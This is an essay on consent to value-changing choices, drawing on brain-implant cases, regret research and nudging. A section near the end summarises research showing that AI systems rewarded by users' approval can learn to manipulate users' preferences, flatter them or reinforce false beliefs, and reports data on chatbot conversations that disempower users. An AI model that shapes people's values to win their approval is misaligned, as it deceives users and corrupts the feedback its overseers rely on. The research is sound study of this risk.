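A 62-year-old Dutch man was admitted to hospital with mania after three years of brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes his chaotic behaviour, megalomania and serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he could judge his situation again, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. According to a later account by Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), the margin between the two states had narrowed as his disease progressed, until no setting gave him both movement and a clear mind.

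He could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself. The doctors asked him while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

The doctors' reason for asking him with the stimulation off seems right. He could then understand both options, whereas with it on he lacked the capacity to decide about his treatment. Some philosophers look for a deeper reason. According to Richter (2026), *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Felicitas Kraemer interprets such a decision in terms of authenticity, and Walter Glannon interprets it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds Kraemer's interpretation somewhat speculative because it rests on one patient's testimony. It would also be hard to apply here.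 After years of illness and stimulation, he was not the man he had been before he fell ill, whether the stimulation was on or off, and the doctors could determine whether he understood his options much more easily than which state was really him.

Wanting to escape being bedridden gave the man a good reason to accept a great deal, and he was not mistaken about his condition. This answers the objection that he couldn't choose freely because almost anything would look better than never leaving his bed. He also knew more than most people who face a transformative choice, because he had already lived in both states and had run up debts while manic. If he misjudged anything, it was perhaps how the mania would feel after several years on a ward.

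What he agreed to is more troubling than how he agreed, because he was authorising a state in which he could no longer give valid consent or withdraw it. It resembles a permanent Ulysses contract. But the doctors could still turn down the stimulation from time to time and ask him again, and anyone who thinks people must be able to withdraw consent should want them to. Without those interruptions, he would have had no way to reconsider, much like Marta.

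Doctors can use capacity to decide whether to ask for consent with stimulation on or off only if the patient lacks capacity in one of those states. Suppose that stimulation makes a woman bolder with money and less patient with her husband, but leaves her perfectly able to understand her treatment. She likes the current setting when the stimulation is on, but wants a lower one when it is off. Richter notes that it is difficult to say in which state doctors should ask for consent, and here neither state obviously takes priority. The off state isn't neutral, because it brings back her symptoms. A doctor could follow whatever she says at each adjustment, but then the outcome would depend on whether the device happened to be on when he asked. He should at least ask in both states and tell her about the disagreement, so that she can consider it in either state.

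### How good the evidence of change is

The best-known study of distress after a successful operation is by Michael Schüpbach and colleagues, who in 2006 reported on 29 people with Parkinson's disease. They interviewed the patients before surgery and again 18 to 24 months later. The patients moved much better and their quality of life had improved, but their social adjustment had not. Seventeen of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only nine of the 16 patients who had been working went back to their jobs. Richter quotes one patient as saying, "I feel like an electric doll".

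All of these patients had the operation, so the study cannot show how many would have had such problems without it. Marital conflict can also arise without a change of personality. Someone who has cared for a sick husband for ten years may find it hard to live with him when he suddenly needs no care, even if he is otherwise the same.

*Becoming more oneself?* reports better experiences among 18 patients who had stimulation for OCD, most of whom felt that they had become more themselves. Yet they described changes much like those that Parkinson's patients report. Both groups became more direct, more irritable and impatient, and freer with their opinions. Patients whose OCD had made them overanxious usually welcomed this. Parkinson's patients mostly want to move again, not to change how they behave, and in them the same changes can become disinhibition. So whether the change is a benefit or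 a side effect depends partly on what the patient wanted from the treatment.

The philosopher Frédéric Gilbert has produced evidence for both sides of the dispute. In a study of 17 patients with deep brain stimulation, he and his colleagues found that those who had felt most alienated by their illness beforehand tended to feel most estranged from themselves afterwards. But in 2018 Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that very few first-hand studies supported the claim that stimulation changes personality. Ethicists had mostly cited one another and a few case reports. *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* repeats the criticism and describes an attempt to gather better evidence, in which researchers questioned Parkinson's patients before surgery and three and six months after it. Overall, the patients' symptoms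 improved and they made progress towards their personal goals.

Clinicians replied to Gilbert's review in 2019. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out that Parkinson's disease itself affects brain regions involved in emotion, motivation and judgement, and can change mood and personality without surgery. A patient who becomes apathetic two years after an operation might have become apathetic anyway. The clinicians also hold that stimulation did not significantly alter patients' values, which is the most important point in dispute for consent.

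Changes in medication also make it harder to tell whether stimulation itself alters personality. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Afterwards, the patients scored lower on persistence, and their relatives reported that they were less likely to think before acting. The study concludes that stimulation is associated with greater impulsivity. However, the patients were also taking less of their Parkinson's medication by then, and such drugs can affect impulsivity too. A randomised trial could help to separate these causes, but *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) names the lack of such trials as a general weakness of the research.

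Single cases sometimes show cause and effect more clearly than these group studies. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after his operation, attacked hospital staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the stimulation, and a moderate dose of an antipsychotic brought it under control. Together with the Dutch case, this is good evidence that stimulation can change how a person behaves, though it doesn't show how often that happens.

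The dispute was still open in 2026. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, from 2023, called the ethical debate about personality largely speculative, and a 2025 review, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, noted that scholars do not agree on a definition of personality. In June 2026, Zhao and Lin argued from interviews and a few striking cases, and did not estimate how common such changes are. The most defensible reading is that stimulation sometimes alters mood and impulse control, that many patients notice no unwelcome change, and that nobody knows how often it lastingly alters what people value.

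Thin evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality does not justify telling patients that it doesn't. In *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease*, roughly 10% of American patients had feared a personality change before surgery, and the fear commonly faded after they talked to a clinician. That is reassuring if the clinician said that such changes happen but nobody knows how often. If the clinician said that they don't happen, a false belief replaced a reasonable worry. An Australian study of 11 patients and their carers, summarised in *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, suggests that many people never hear about the possibility. Neither group seemed very aware that personality change was a risk, though some of them went on to experience it.

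### The woman who wanted to stay changed

An implant can also change someone in a way she wants to keep. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people who received the first implant designed to warn of epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, a computer learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held device signalled when a seizure was likely. The patient could then take medication or get somewhere safe.

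Four of the six patients felt more in control of their lives, and one mostly ignored the device. Patient 3 had coped with her epilepsy by pretending it didn't exist. The device was "always beeping and always red", which made this impossible, and she fell into a depression like her earlier ones. Patient 6, who had hated her epilepsy, said that "with this device I found myself". The two women had much the same operation, and it is hard to see what their doctors could have told them beforehand to prepare them both.

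Gilbert and colleagues suggest that trials could turn away people who already have trouble reconciling their illness with their self-image, at least until researchers know more. The proposal might have spared Patient 3. But six interviews are weak evidence for it, and Gilbert and colleagues say that their findings do not generalise. It would also take the decision away from capable adults, some of whom might have done well.

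Rita Leggett, who took part in the same trial and may be Patient 6, was 49 and had had epilepsy all her life. According to downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she told herself "I deserve this" just before the anaesthetic took hold. The device made her feel safe, and she came to feel that they had become one. But its maker, a Seattle company called NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013, and the implant's battery was designed to last only three years. She and her husband tried to buy the device and offered to remortgage their house, according to jmason.ie (2024), quoting *MIT Technology Review*. "I would've done anything to keep it," she told researchers, according to the Star-Telegram. In interviews over six years, she described a lasting sense of loss.

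Zhao and Lin call the removal of the patient's implant non-voluntary, although no one physically forced her into surgery. Her doctors let her keep it for as long as they thought they could. They worried that the battery would run out, a wire would break or the wound would become infected, and that the company would no longer be there to help. She seems to have agreed in the end, but only because she had no workable alternative.

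Her case leads Zhao and Lin to separate two questions that a single consent form usually combines. The first is whether the participant validly agreed, at the start, to have the device put in and later taken out. The second is whether her agreement to its removal still has authority once she has lived with it. They think the agreement can be valid when she makes it and later lose its authority over the removal. She agreed to the removal of a piece of medical equipment, but she may since have come to rely on it to act and to experience it as part of herself. They quote a user of a robotic arm who had stopped saying that she moved the arm and instead said, "I moved my arm."

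They say that a transformative experience alone would not have this effect, since illness and childbirth are transformative too. In their view, it also matters that the device has become part of how the person thinks and acts. They may not need this much theory. Removing an implant is surgery, and a capable adult can refuse surgery even if she once agreed to it. Leggett's refusal would have deserved respect even if she had thought of the device as only a useful alarm.

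The idea that the device had become part of her might be more useful for deciding what anyone owed her after she refused surgery. The implant was no use to her without a battery, spare parts and someone who could repair it, and her right to refuse surgery did not oblige anybody to supply these. If the sponsor had a duty to do so, it was because it had encouraged her to depend on the device, and it should have planned for this before the trial began, while there was still money.

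Her preference had also changed since she signed, as the Dutch patient's presumably did whenever his stimulation was on. Doctors could reasonably discount his manic preferences, but a person's wishes should not be discounted merely because a device helped to form them. She still had the capacity to decide, remembered life without the device, and could explain what she would lose, so doctors could not reasonably discount her preference.

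### What consent procedures now ask

van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, have turned lessons like these into instructions for researchers and ethics committees, mainly in Europe. They write "must" where the law requires something, "should" where ethical guidelines do, and "it is recommended" where they are relying on academic work.

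They want consent to be a series of conversations. Researchers would check what participants understand throughout the study and ask for consent again, both at points fixed in advance, such as after screening, and when something important happens, including a change in the participant's character or mental state. Psychologists would compare each participant's well-being before the implant, with it switched on, with it switched off, and at the end of the study. Nobody can try out an implant without having the operation, so these comparisons are the nearest thing to a trial period.

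An independent person, such as a relative or a clinical psychologist, can help judge whether a participant with a mental health condition has the capacity to decide. The doctors who treat a participant should stay out of the consent process. Researchers should find out whether a partner or relative is able and willing to help with the study, and ask for that person's consent too. Relatives can notice changes that the patient does not, as they may have done in the study of 40 Parkinson's patients. But a relative who has to live with the patient has her own interests, and might report that he has changed for the worse when he thinks he is finally standing up for himself.

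Before implanting the device, researchers must explain how the study could end. The device may stay in and keep working, stay in switched off, or be removed. Participants should hear about the costs, the psychological risks of losing the device, and whether scar tissue could rule them out for a better one later. The guidance recommends treating removal as a separate phase that needs fresh consent. It also says ethics committees should consider what would happen if the manufacturer went bankrupt, and that a study should not start without enough money for participants to keep the implant or have it removed.

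One recommendation is awkward: nobody may force a participant to have the device removed, but researchers may exclude people who say at the start that they would refuse. A candidate therefore has to say that she would accept removal, though she remains free to change her mind. This is defensible if the researchers treat her answer as what she now expects and don't hold her to it as a promise, because she can't yet know what she would be giving up.

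Some studies do not meet existing standards on consent and care afterwards, according to the guidance. Zhao and Lin find that China's ethical guidelines from 2024 to 2026 cover disclosure and the right to withdraw, but not cases where a participant has come to depend on a device and wants to keep it. Hubei Province has set a reimbursement price of 3,139 yuan for removing an interface. Zhao and Lin argue that hospitals may come to treat removal as the default if there is no equally clear arrangement for keeping one in.

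UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes, but it gives governments a common starting point for their own laws. According to a summary on UNESCO's British website, one aim is for people to make free and informed decisions about their nervous system, without open or hidden coercion. Workers must opt in individually and be able to opt out at any time, and consumer devices should have an easy-to-use opt-out. Schools need oversight that looks for dependency and loss of skill. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, working from the draft, interpret it as also supporting insurance against a manufacturer's bankruptcy and a participant's right to decide about removal of the implant.

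Most of this concerns whether people can say no, at the beginning and later. The Recommendation could hardly require people to foresee what a device will do to them. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025) want to go further for implants that don't treat an illness. In *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, they call for a halt to such implants until scientists properly understand their effects on the mind. On that view, it is not enough to tell a healthy customer that the effects are unknown.

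Procedures can also help people to judge what they can know. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, a man losing his voice to ALS, a paralysing disease, describes his decision to join a trial of a speech implant. The decision was easy because he was desperate to go on talking to people, but he took a long time over it because he wanted to be sure of the team. He couldn't know how well the implant would work or what using it would be like, but he could find out whether the researchers would look after him if it went badly.

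### An implant with an off switch and a contract without one

The implant cases count against the view that nobody can consent to an unforeseeable change. The man with ALS seems to have given valid consent, and so do most people who accept stimulation for Parkinson's disease. But the cases also suggest that valid consent at the start leaves later questions open. Zhao and Lin confine their argument to devices that become part of how a person acts, but one of their reasons, that the participant has since learned something important she could not have known when she signed, applies more widely. If that is a reason to ask Leggett again before removing her implant, it is also a reason to ask Marta again before the system sells her flat in the tenth year, even if her original consent was valid.

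The Dutch doctors could restore their patient's judgement by adjusting a setting, and then compare what he said in the two states. This comparison would be harder to make with Marta, because suspending the system for a week would not give her back the habits of a woman who had always run her own affairs. In this respect she is more like Leggett, whose old life did not return when the surgeon removed the device.

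The treatments also differ from the contract because people still make the decisions. A clinician chooses the setting for a stimulator's pulses, and the patient still decides where to live and what to spend. Richter thinks people can hand a device almost complete responsibility for *how* to reach a goal, and some responsibility for choosing between goals, provided that they can understand, challenge and interrupt what it does. Richter also thinks they should not hand over any moral responsibility. Marta's contract fails this test because the system would set the goals and nobody could interrupt it.

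Patients with newer implants come a little closer to ceding control, because some stimulators record brain activity and adjust themselves. Richter discusses an imaginary patient, Cora, who has such an implant for depression. At a funeral it might detect her sadness and start to lift her mood, although she has every reason to be sad. Asking her permission before each adjustment would protect her, but would be impractical if the device adjusted itself several times a day. Cora would gradually lose track of which feelings were her own response to events. Even so, the device would control only one aspect of her life, and she or her doctor could have it switched off.

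Illness also matters, because Parkinson's disease gets worse and may alter a patient's personality with or without surgery. Refusing the implant would therefore not have kept him as he was. Marta is well, so she is more like the healthy customers whom Bublitz and colleagues want to protect.

Finally, an implant changes one person, while the people around her stay much the same. Her husband can point out that she has started giving money away, and her doctor can check the settings. When UNESCO adopted its Recommendation, one of its officials told UN News (2025) that the more people surrender to such tools, the more the tools will take over. Others could still notice if a single patient surrendered too much, but if the whole town did, only outsiders could notice, such as relatives in towns that had not signed.

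## Whether later approval shows that consent was good

Suppose that ten years after signing the contract, Marta tells a niece visiting from another town that it was the best decision of her life. The niece had argued against signing. Should she now admit that she was wrong?

*Later approval* is a favourable judgement of a choice by the person or society it changed. It can't create consent after the event. If the company had forged Marta's signature, she might have forgiven it by now, but she still would not have agreed. At most, her approval is evidence that signing suited her, or that she understood the offer well enough when she accepted it. The strength of that evidence depends on why she approves.

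### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make decisions by predicting what they will later approve of. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old could use the same reasoning to decide to have a baby, since she expects to love the child and not wish she had waited. Her prediction is probably right, yet hardly anyone thinks she should go ahead.

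Harman thinks it is perfectly reasonable for the young mother to prefer a life with her child in it, even if the mother admits that waiting would have been wiser. In Harman's view, love does not distort the mother's judgement. But the fact that a preference will be reasonable later does not make it a guide to what to prefer now. This kind of reasoning is more plausible for beliefs. If you knew that tomorrow you would believe something on better evidence and with your judgement intact, you might as well believe it today, because the truth will not have changed. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, and the girl does not love the child yet.

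If she waits, she will also be glad, because she will love the child she has in her twenties. She also shouldn't simply pick the option that would make her gladder. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. She would be passionately glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly satisfied if she didn't, since prudence rarely inspires much passion.

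Harman applies this to a more controversial case, cochlear implants for deaf babies. Parents who decide against the implant will probably come to love the deaf adult their child becomes, with a character shaped by deafness, and he may well be glad of their decision too. Some deaf campaigners conclude from this that nobody should give babies the implant. Harman replies that people can value a deaf adult exactly as he is and still choose hearing for a baby. She also thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people dispute, but her reply doesn't depend on that.

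In her view, expecting to be glad of a choice is normally a good reason to think it is right, but several things can defeat that reason. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from attachment to someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Marta's approval could easily have that last cause. After ten years, she may find it hard to see herself in a woman who chose her own doctors and argued with her bank. She could reasonably prefer the person she has become, but her niece could learn very little from that preference about whether Marta should have signed.

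Parfit's young Russian wants to make sure his later approval will not count. He signs a document that will give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them, and that can be revoked only if his wife agrees. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and in middle age he does ask. If later approval always settled the matter, she should agree, since he would be delighted to keep the land.

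But it would be just as odd to always side with the earlier self. If he had wanted to leave the land to a violent militia when he was young, his wife would be right to welcome his change of mind. So she needs to know why he changed his mind. She has some reason to listen if he has learned that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders, but much less if he has simply grown used to expensive dinners.

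### Policies that people approve of afterwards

Governments also appeal to later approval to justify nudges. A *nudge* steers people towards an option without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive, often by changing how the options appear. Pettigrew's blog post *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) gives examples of how much presentation matters: car buyers tend to buy from the first sales assistant they meet, and voters with no strong preference tend to pick the name at the top of the ballot. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, proposed that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

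Later approval works well as a test when people already have a standard to judge by. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, mentions people who know what they want and need help getting it, as a driver might need a clear road sign, and people with a self-control problem, like a smoker who wants to quit. The test is harder to apply when people would be content with the results of either of two different nudges, or when the nudge itself produces the preference that people later judge it by.

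Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. In Marta's town, for instance, the order of the options on the ballot might decide the vote, and the residents might be glad of either result. Paul and Sunstein think comparing people's welfare under each option might break the tie, although two lives that different may be hard to compare.

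Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes the objection further by arguing that the test can give the wrong answer, because someone may approve of a nudge only as a result of the change it caused. One of his examples is a government that nudges a person towards adopting a child. He looks for a better test, and his rule for weighing present and later selves suggests one that also counts what the person valued beforehand. Marta's later verdict would then not be enough on its own to justify steering her towards the contract. It would still count, though, so a system that could make it more favourable would strengthen its own case for steering her.

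### What regret studies measure

Medicine has more data on later approval than any other field, mostly from surveys about regret. Surrogacy is a good example because of the old argument that no woman can foresee how she will feel about giving up the child. In studies such as the one by Vasanti Jadva and colleagues, who contacted surrogates ten years after the birth, a large majority had no regrets. Karen Busby and Delaney Vun reviewed the research in 2010 and inferred that surrogates "make their decisions with informed consent".

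Later approval doesn't show that consent was good. One surrogate may have known how the pregnancy would feel and been right to expect that she could cope. Another may have had no idea how it would feel, but the experience may have made her someone who takes pride in what she did. If a researcher asks both women whether they regret it, both will say no. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would need to know what each woman expected and valued before the pregnancy.

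Some studies provide a little of this. People with body integrity identity disorder feel that a healthy part of their body, often a leg, does not belong to them. Some want a surgeon to remove it, usually so that their body will match who they feel they really are. Erich Kasten and Sarah Noll (2014) studied 21 people who had had an amputation or a similar change. They were very happy with their bodies and felt complete, and none regretted it. This result is more informative than a low regret rate alone because the operation did what such patients say they want it to do. Many had also rehearsed the change, for instance by tying up a leg and using crutches. Still, these 21 people wanted the change badly enough to get it, so their experience can't show how it would go for others.

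Regret after gender-affirming surgery has been studied in many more patients. A meta-analysis by Valeria Bustos and colleagues (2021) pooled 27 studies of nearly 8,000 patients and found that about 1% regretted the surgery. The studies did not all measure regret in the same way, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, such a low rate makes it hard to argue that the risk of regret justifies refusing the surgery. The surgery is also less likely to have created a patient's approval if the patient had wanted the same result for years beforehand. But the low rate does not by itself show how well patients understood what life afterwards would be like.

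Regret is much more common among women who are sterilised young. In an American study that followed women for up to 14 years, Susan Hillis and colleagues (1999) put the chance of regret at about 20% for women who had the operation at 30 or younger, and 6% for those who were older. Sterilisation doesn't make a woman prefer a childless life or hide from her a later wish for a baby, so her verdict is fairly independent of what the surgeon did. Some of the women who regretted the operation may have known that they might change their minds and reasonably accepted the risk, so the 20% figure doesn't show that a fifth of the younger women misunderstood the operation.

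All of these studies also leave out people who wanted a treatment and did not get it. If doctors refused to sterilise any woman under 30, they would prevent some women from regretting sterilisation, but some of the women they refused would have unwanted pregnancies, and a study of sterilisation would not count those women's regret.

Comparing people's predictions with what they later felt would avoid some of these problems. But Mathony and Messerli found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes poorly, though no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, which gives little reason for confidence in such predictions. Reports from other people can help too. In the study of ayahuasca retreats, participants reported a change that their friends and families did not see, and interviews with the participants alone would have missed this.

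### When an AI system can change its own judge

A surgeon gains little if an operation changes a patient's values, but a company that trains an AI system to win its clients' approval could gain a great deal if the system learned to change what they approve of. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically why a system might learn to do this.

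Carroll and colleagues model a person whose *reward function* can change. A reward function is a rule that scores everything an AI system might do by how much the person wants it, and designers usually assume that each person has a single fixed one. In the model, the person's cognitive state at each step, θ, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can change both θ and the outside world, which goes from *s* to *s*′. The score is R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), so the same person can score the same event differently in a different state of mind.

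Their simplest example has a man called Bob, who has only two such states. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at 100. Suppose that he scores being left alone at 0 in both states, and that he starts in his natural state. If Bob's opinion at each moment counts, three steps of conspiracy theories score

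−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

which is better than the 0 for leaving him alone. If his final opinion counts for every step, they score 3 × 100 = 300. In that case a single step is enough to make the manipulation worthwhile, because Bob approves of it as soon as it has worked.

Scoring a system by people's final opinion makes their later approval its goal, and Carroll and colleagues think this gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people. They compare it to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people read several answers and say which they prefer. A chatbot can win their preference by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues examine eight goals, and none avoids the problem without a serious drawback.

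| Whose opinion counts | What the system does to Bob | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it has three steps or more | Rewards manipulation |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Rewards manipulation even more freely |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
| What Bob's would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving his values beyond that |
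| Bob's at each moment, but with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Forbids helpful influence too |
| Bob's now, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays off immediately, such as clickbait |
| Whichever the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Every possible Bob's, and all must prefer the result to inaction | Leaves him alone | A single objection blocks any change |

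Leaving Bob alone looks right because the example is about conspiracy theories, but the same numbers could describe a lonely man who hates the idea of joining a choir and would love it after one evening. The goals that protect Bob from conspiracy theories would also keep the lonely man out of the choir. Carroll and colleagues point out that we may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

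Sticking to the person's original wishes is not always safer. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Similarly, if Marta signed because she wanted comfort above all, a system that kept serving that wish could ignore her discovery that she missed making decisions.

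Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about time that is a problem for a permanent contract. Suppose a person can be in two states of mind, can't return to the original one after leaving it, and has her opinion counted at each moment. If the system can get a higher average score from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one, changing her becomes worthwhile over a long enough period. Marta might complain bitterly for the first two years, but under a contract with no end date, the system has time to make up for that. The result shows that a system could have an incentive to change her without anyone at the company intending it, though not that a real system would find such a strategy or be able to carry it out.

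### What chatbot users approve of

Some evidence from everyday AI use suggests that people like being influenced in ways that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might disempower the user. The assistant might distort her view of reality, for example by agreeing that the government was following her. She might let it make moral judgements for her, such as whether her partner was a bad person, or let it do things that ought to express her own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship.

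Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. These are mostly cases of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what she did next.

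Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds were rated above average. They then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who had sent a message the assistant wrote for them sometimes regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations in which people had acted against their values were rated well below average. But most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it kept believing it, and their conversations were still rated above average.

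A plausible explanation is that someone who sends a bad message soon gets an angry reply from a person the assistant hasn't influenced, whereas someone who believes a conspiracy theory has to check it using the same judgement they used to accept it. If so, approval is least reliable when the assistant has most influenced the person's judgement.

The study can't establish this, however. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation, their classifiers made mistakes, and people who rate a chatbot may not be typical users. Many users also arrived with the false belief and wanted the assistant to agree, so their ratings may show only that people enjoy agreement. Some people may also want to defer, which Sharma and colleagues don't consider harmful in itself. They also tested the kind of model that companies use to score answers during training. On 360 artificial prompts, it neither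 strongly encouraged disempowering answers nor reliably discouraged them.

Marta might sincerely tell her niece that nobody talked her into anything. For *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people in Moscow 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Some of the others joined a video call with six actors and answered after four of them. The rest first heard answers from a supposed AI system, either with or without a sentence or two of moral reasoning. For 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers scripted answers that went against what people normally say.

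The AI system that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the actors did. On a scale where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The difference between the actors and the AI that gave reasons was not statistically significant, though the study was too small to show that their influence was equal. Participants also wrote down a private answer each time. With the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons. One participant who had noticed "something of a hint" from the AI still felt that the decision was entirely their own.

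Venerina and colleagues conclude that the reasoning AI really changed people's minds, while the actors mostly got them to go along in public. That may be right, although nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond the session. Good advice also changes people's minds by giving them reasons. But the researchers had chosen the answers in advance, and people could still feel that they had reached them by themselves, which should worry the niece.

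### When approval is evidence

Suppose the niece starts out thinking it equally likely that the contract was good or bad for Marta. If it was good, there is a 90% chance that Marta will approve of it. If it was bad but Marta can still judge it for herself, there is a 30% chance. These numbers are invented, but with them Marta's approval should raise the niece's confidence that the contract was good to

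(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If the system would have persuaded Marta to approve even of a contract that was bad for her, the 30% becomes 90%, and the same calculation gives 50%, which was the niece's starting estimate. Marta may be equally sincere and happy in both cases, but her approval is evidence that the contract was good only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad one.

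The niece could look for signs that clients are able to disapprove. If 5% of them complain and some leave, the satisfaction of the rest is stronger evidence than it would be if nobody had complained in 20 years. It would also help if Marta could describe something that would have made her regret signing, and if she still noticed the system's smaller mistakes. The Dutch patient's doctors had an easier way to check, since they could switch off his stimulation and ask him again.

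It also matters who produced the approval. If the company trained its system to raise clients' satisfaction scores, it can't offer high scores as independent proof that the system is good for them. Better evidence would come from having someone outside the company measure things that clients said they cared about before they signed, such as seeing friends or staying out of hospital. The company could also accept half of its applicants at random and ask the rest to wait a few years, so that researchers could compare the two groups by the standards the applicants held when they applied.

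Approval can still be worth something when somebody hoped to produce it. A piano teacher wants her pupil to love music, and if he does, her efforts are part of the reason. But he can listen to music that she didn't choose, hear what other teachers think of her methods, and give up if he is bored, so his love of music has lasted despite plenty of chances to fade.

The residents' fondness for their council needs the same scrutiny, because they grew up with it and their schools probably taught them to value it. But they have at least heard people attack the council at every election, and they know of towns that are run differently. Children who grew up under the system might approve of it just as warmly, but their approval would deserve the same weight only if the town let them hear from its opponents and gave them a real chance to vote it out.

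## Ceding control by small steps

Few people will get an offer like Marta's. It is easier to imagine her starting with a free assistant that reminds her when bills are due. She soon lets it pay them, because it never misses a due date. Later it moves her savings to a better account, finds her a new doctor when hers retires, and arranges her move to a smaller flat. She agrees to every step, and nobody asks her to give up the final say. Fifteen years later, she lives much as she would have under the contract, but it is not obvious that she has consented to living that way.

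### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had a word for what happened to Marta. In *Opting*, a 1984/85 essay that she later reworked as *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Someone offered a bowl of identical sweets has no reason to take one rather than another, and just picks. At the other extreme, a person *opts* when she makes a choice that she knows will change her core beliefs and values and be prohibitively hard to reverse. She also goes on measuring her life against the option she rejected. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved.

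Opting, like other choices that change a person's values, is hard to do rationally because it alters the beliefs and values the person decides with, which Ullmann-Margalit calls the *rationality base*. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (Oxford University Press, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who could acquire a foreign friend's whole set of tastes and habits.

People can also change their lives this much without opting. Someone *converts* if she knows her life is about to change but feels she has no alternative, as Ullmann-Margalit suspects was true of the Apostles. Someone *drifts* if she knows she is making decisions but never sees that any of them is big. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whom Ullmann-Margalit quotes, thought people sometimes get locked into a career or marriage this way. They also cited a study suggesting that many lawbreakers drift into crime.

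Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but she suggests a way to avoid having to. A person can break the big step into several smaller, reversible ones. A woman unsure about marrying a man could live with him first. An academic offered a job in a country he has never visited could teach there for a term, then bring his family for a year. By the time he makes the final decision, it may be an ordinary one. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* lists the same strategy as "testing-the-waters".

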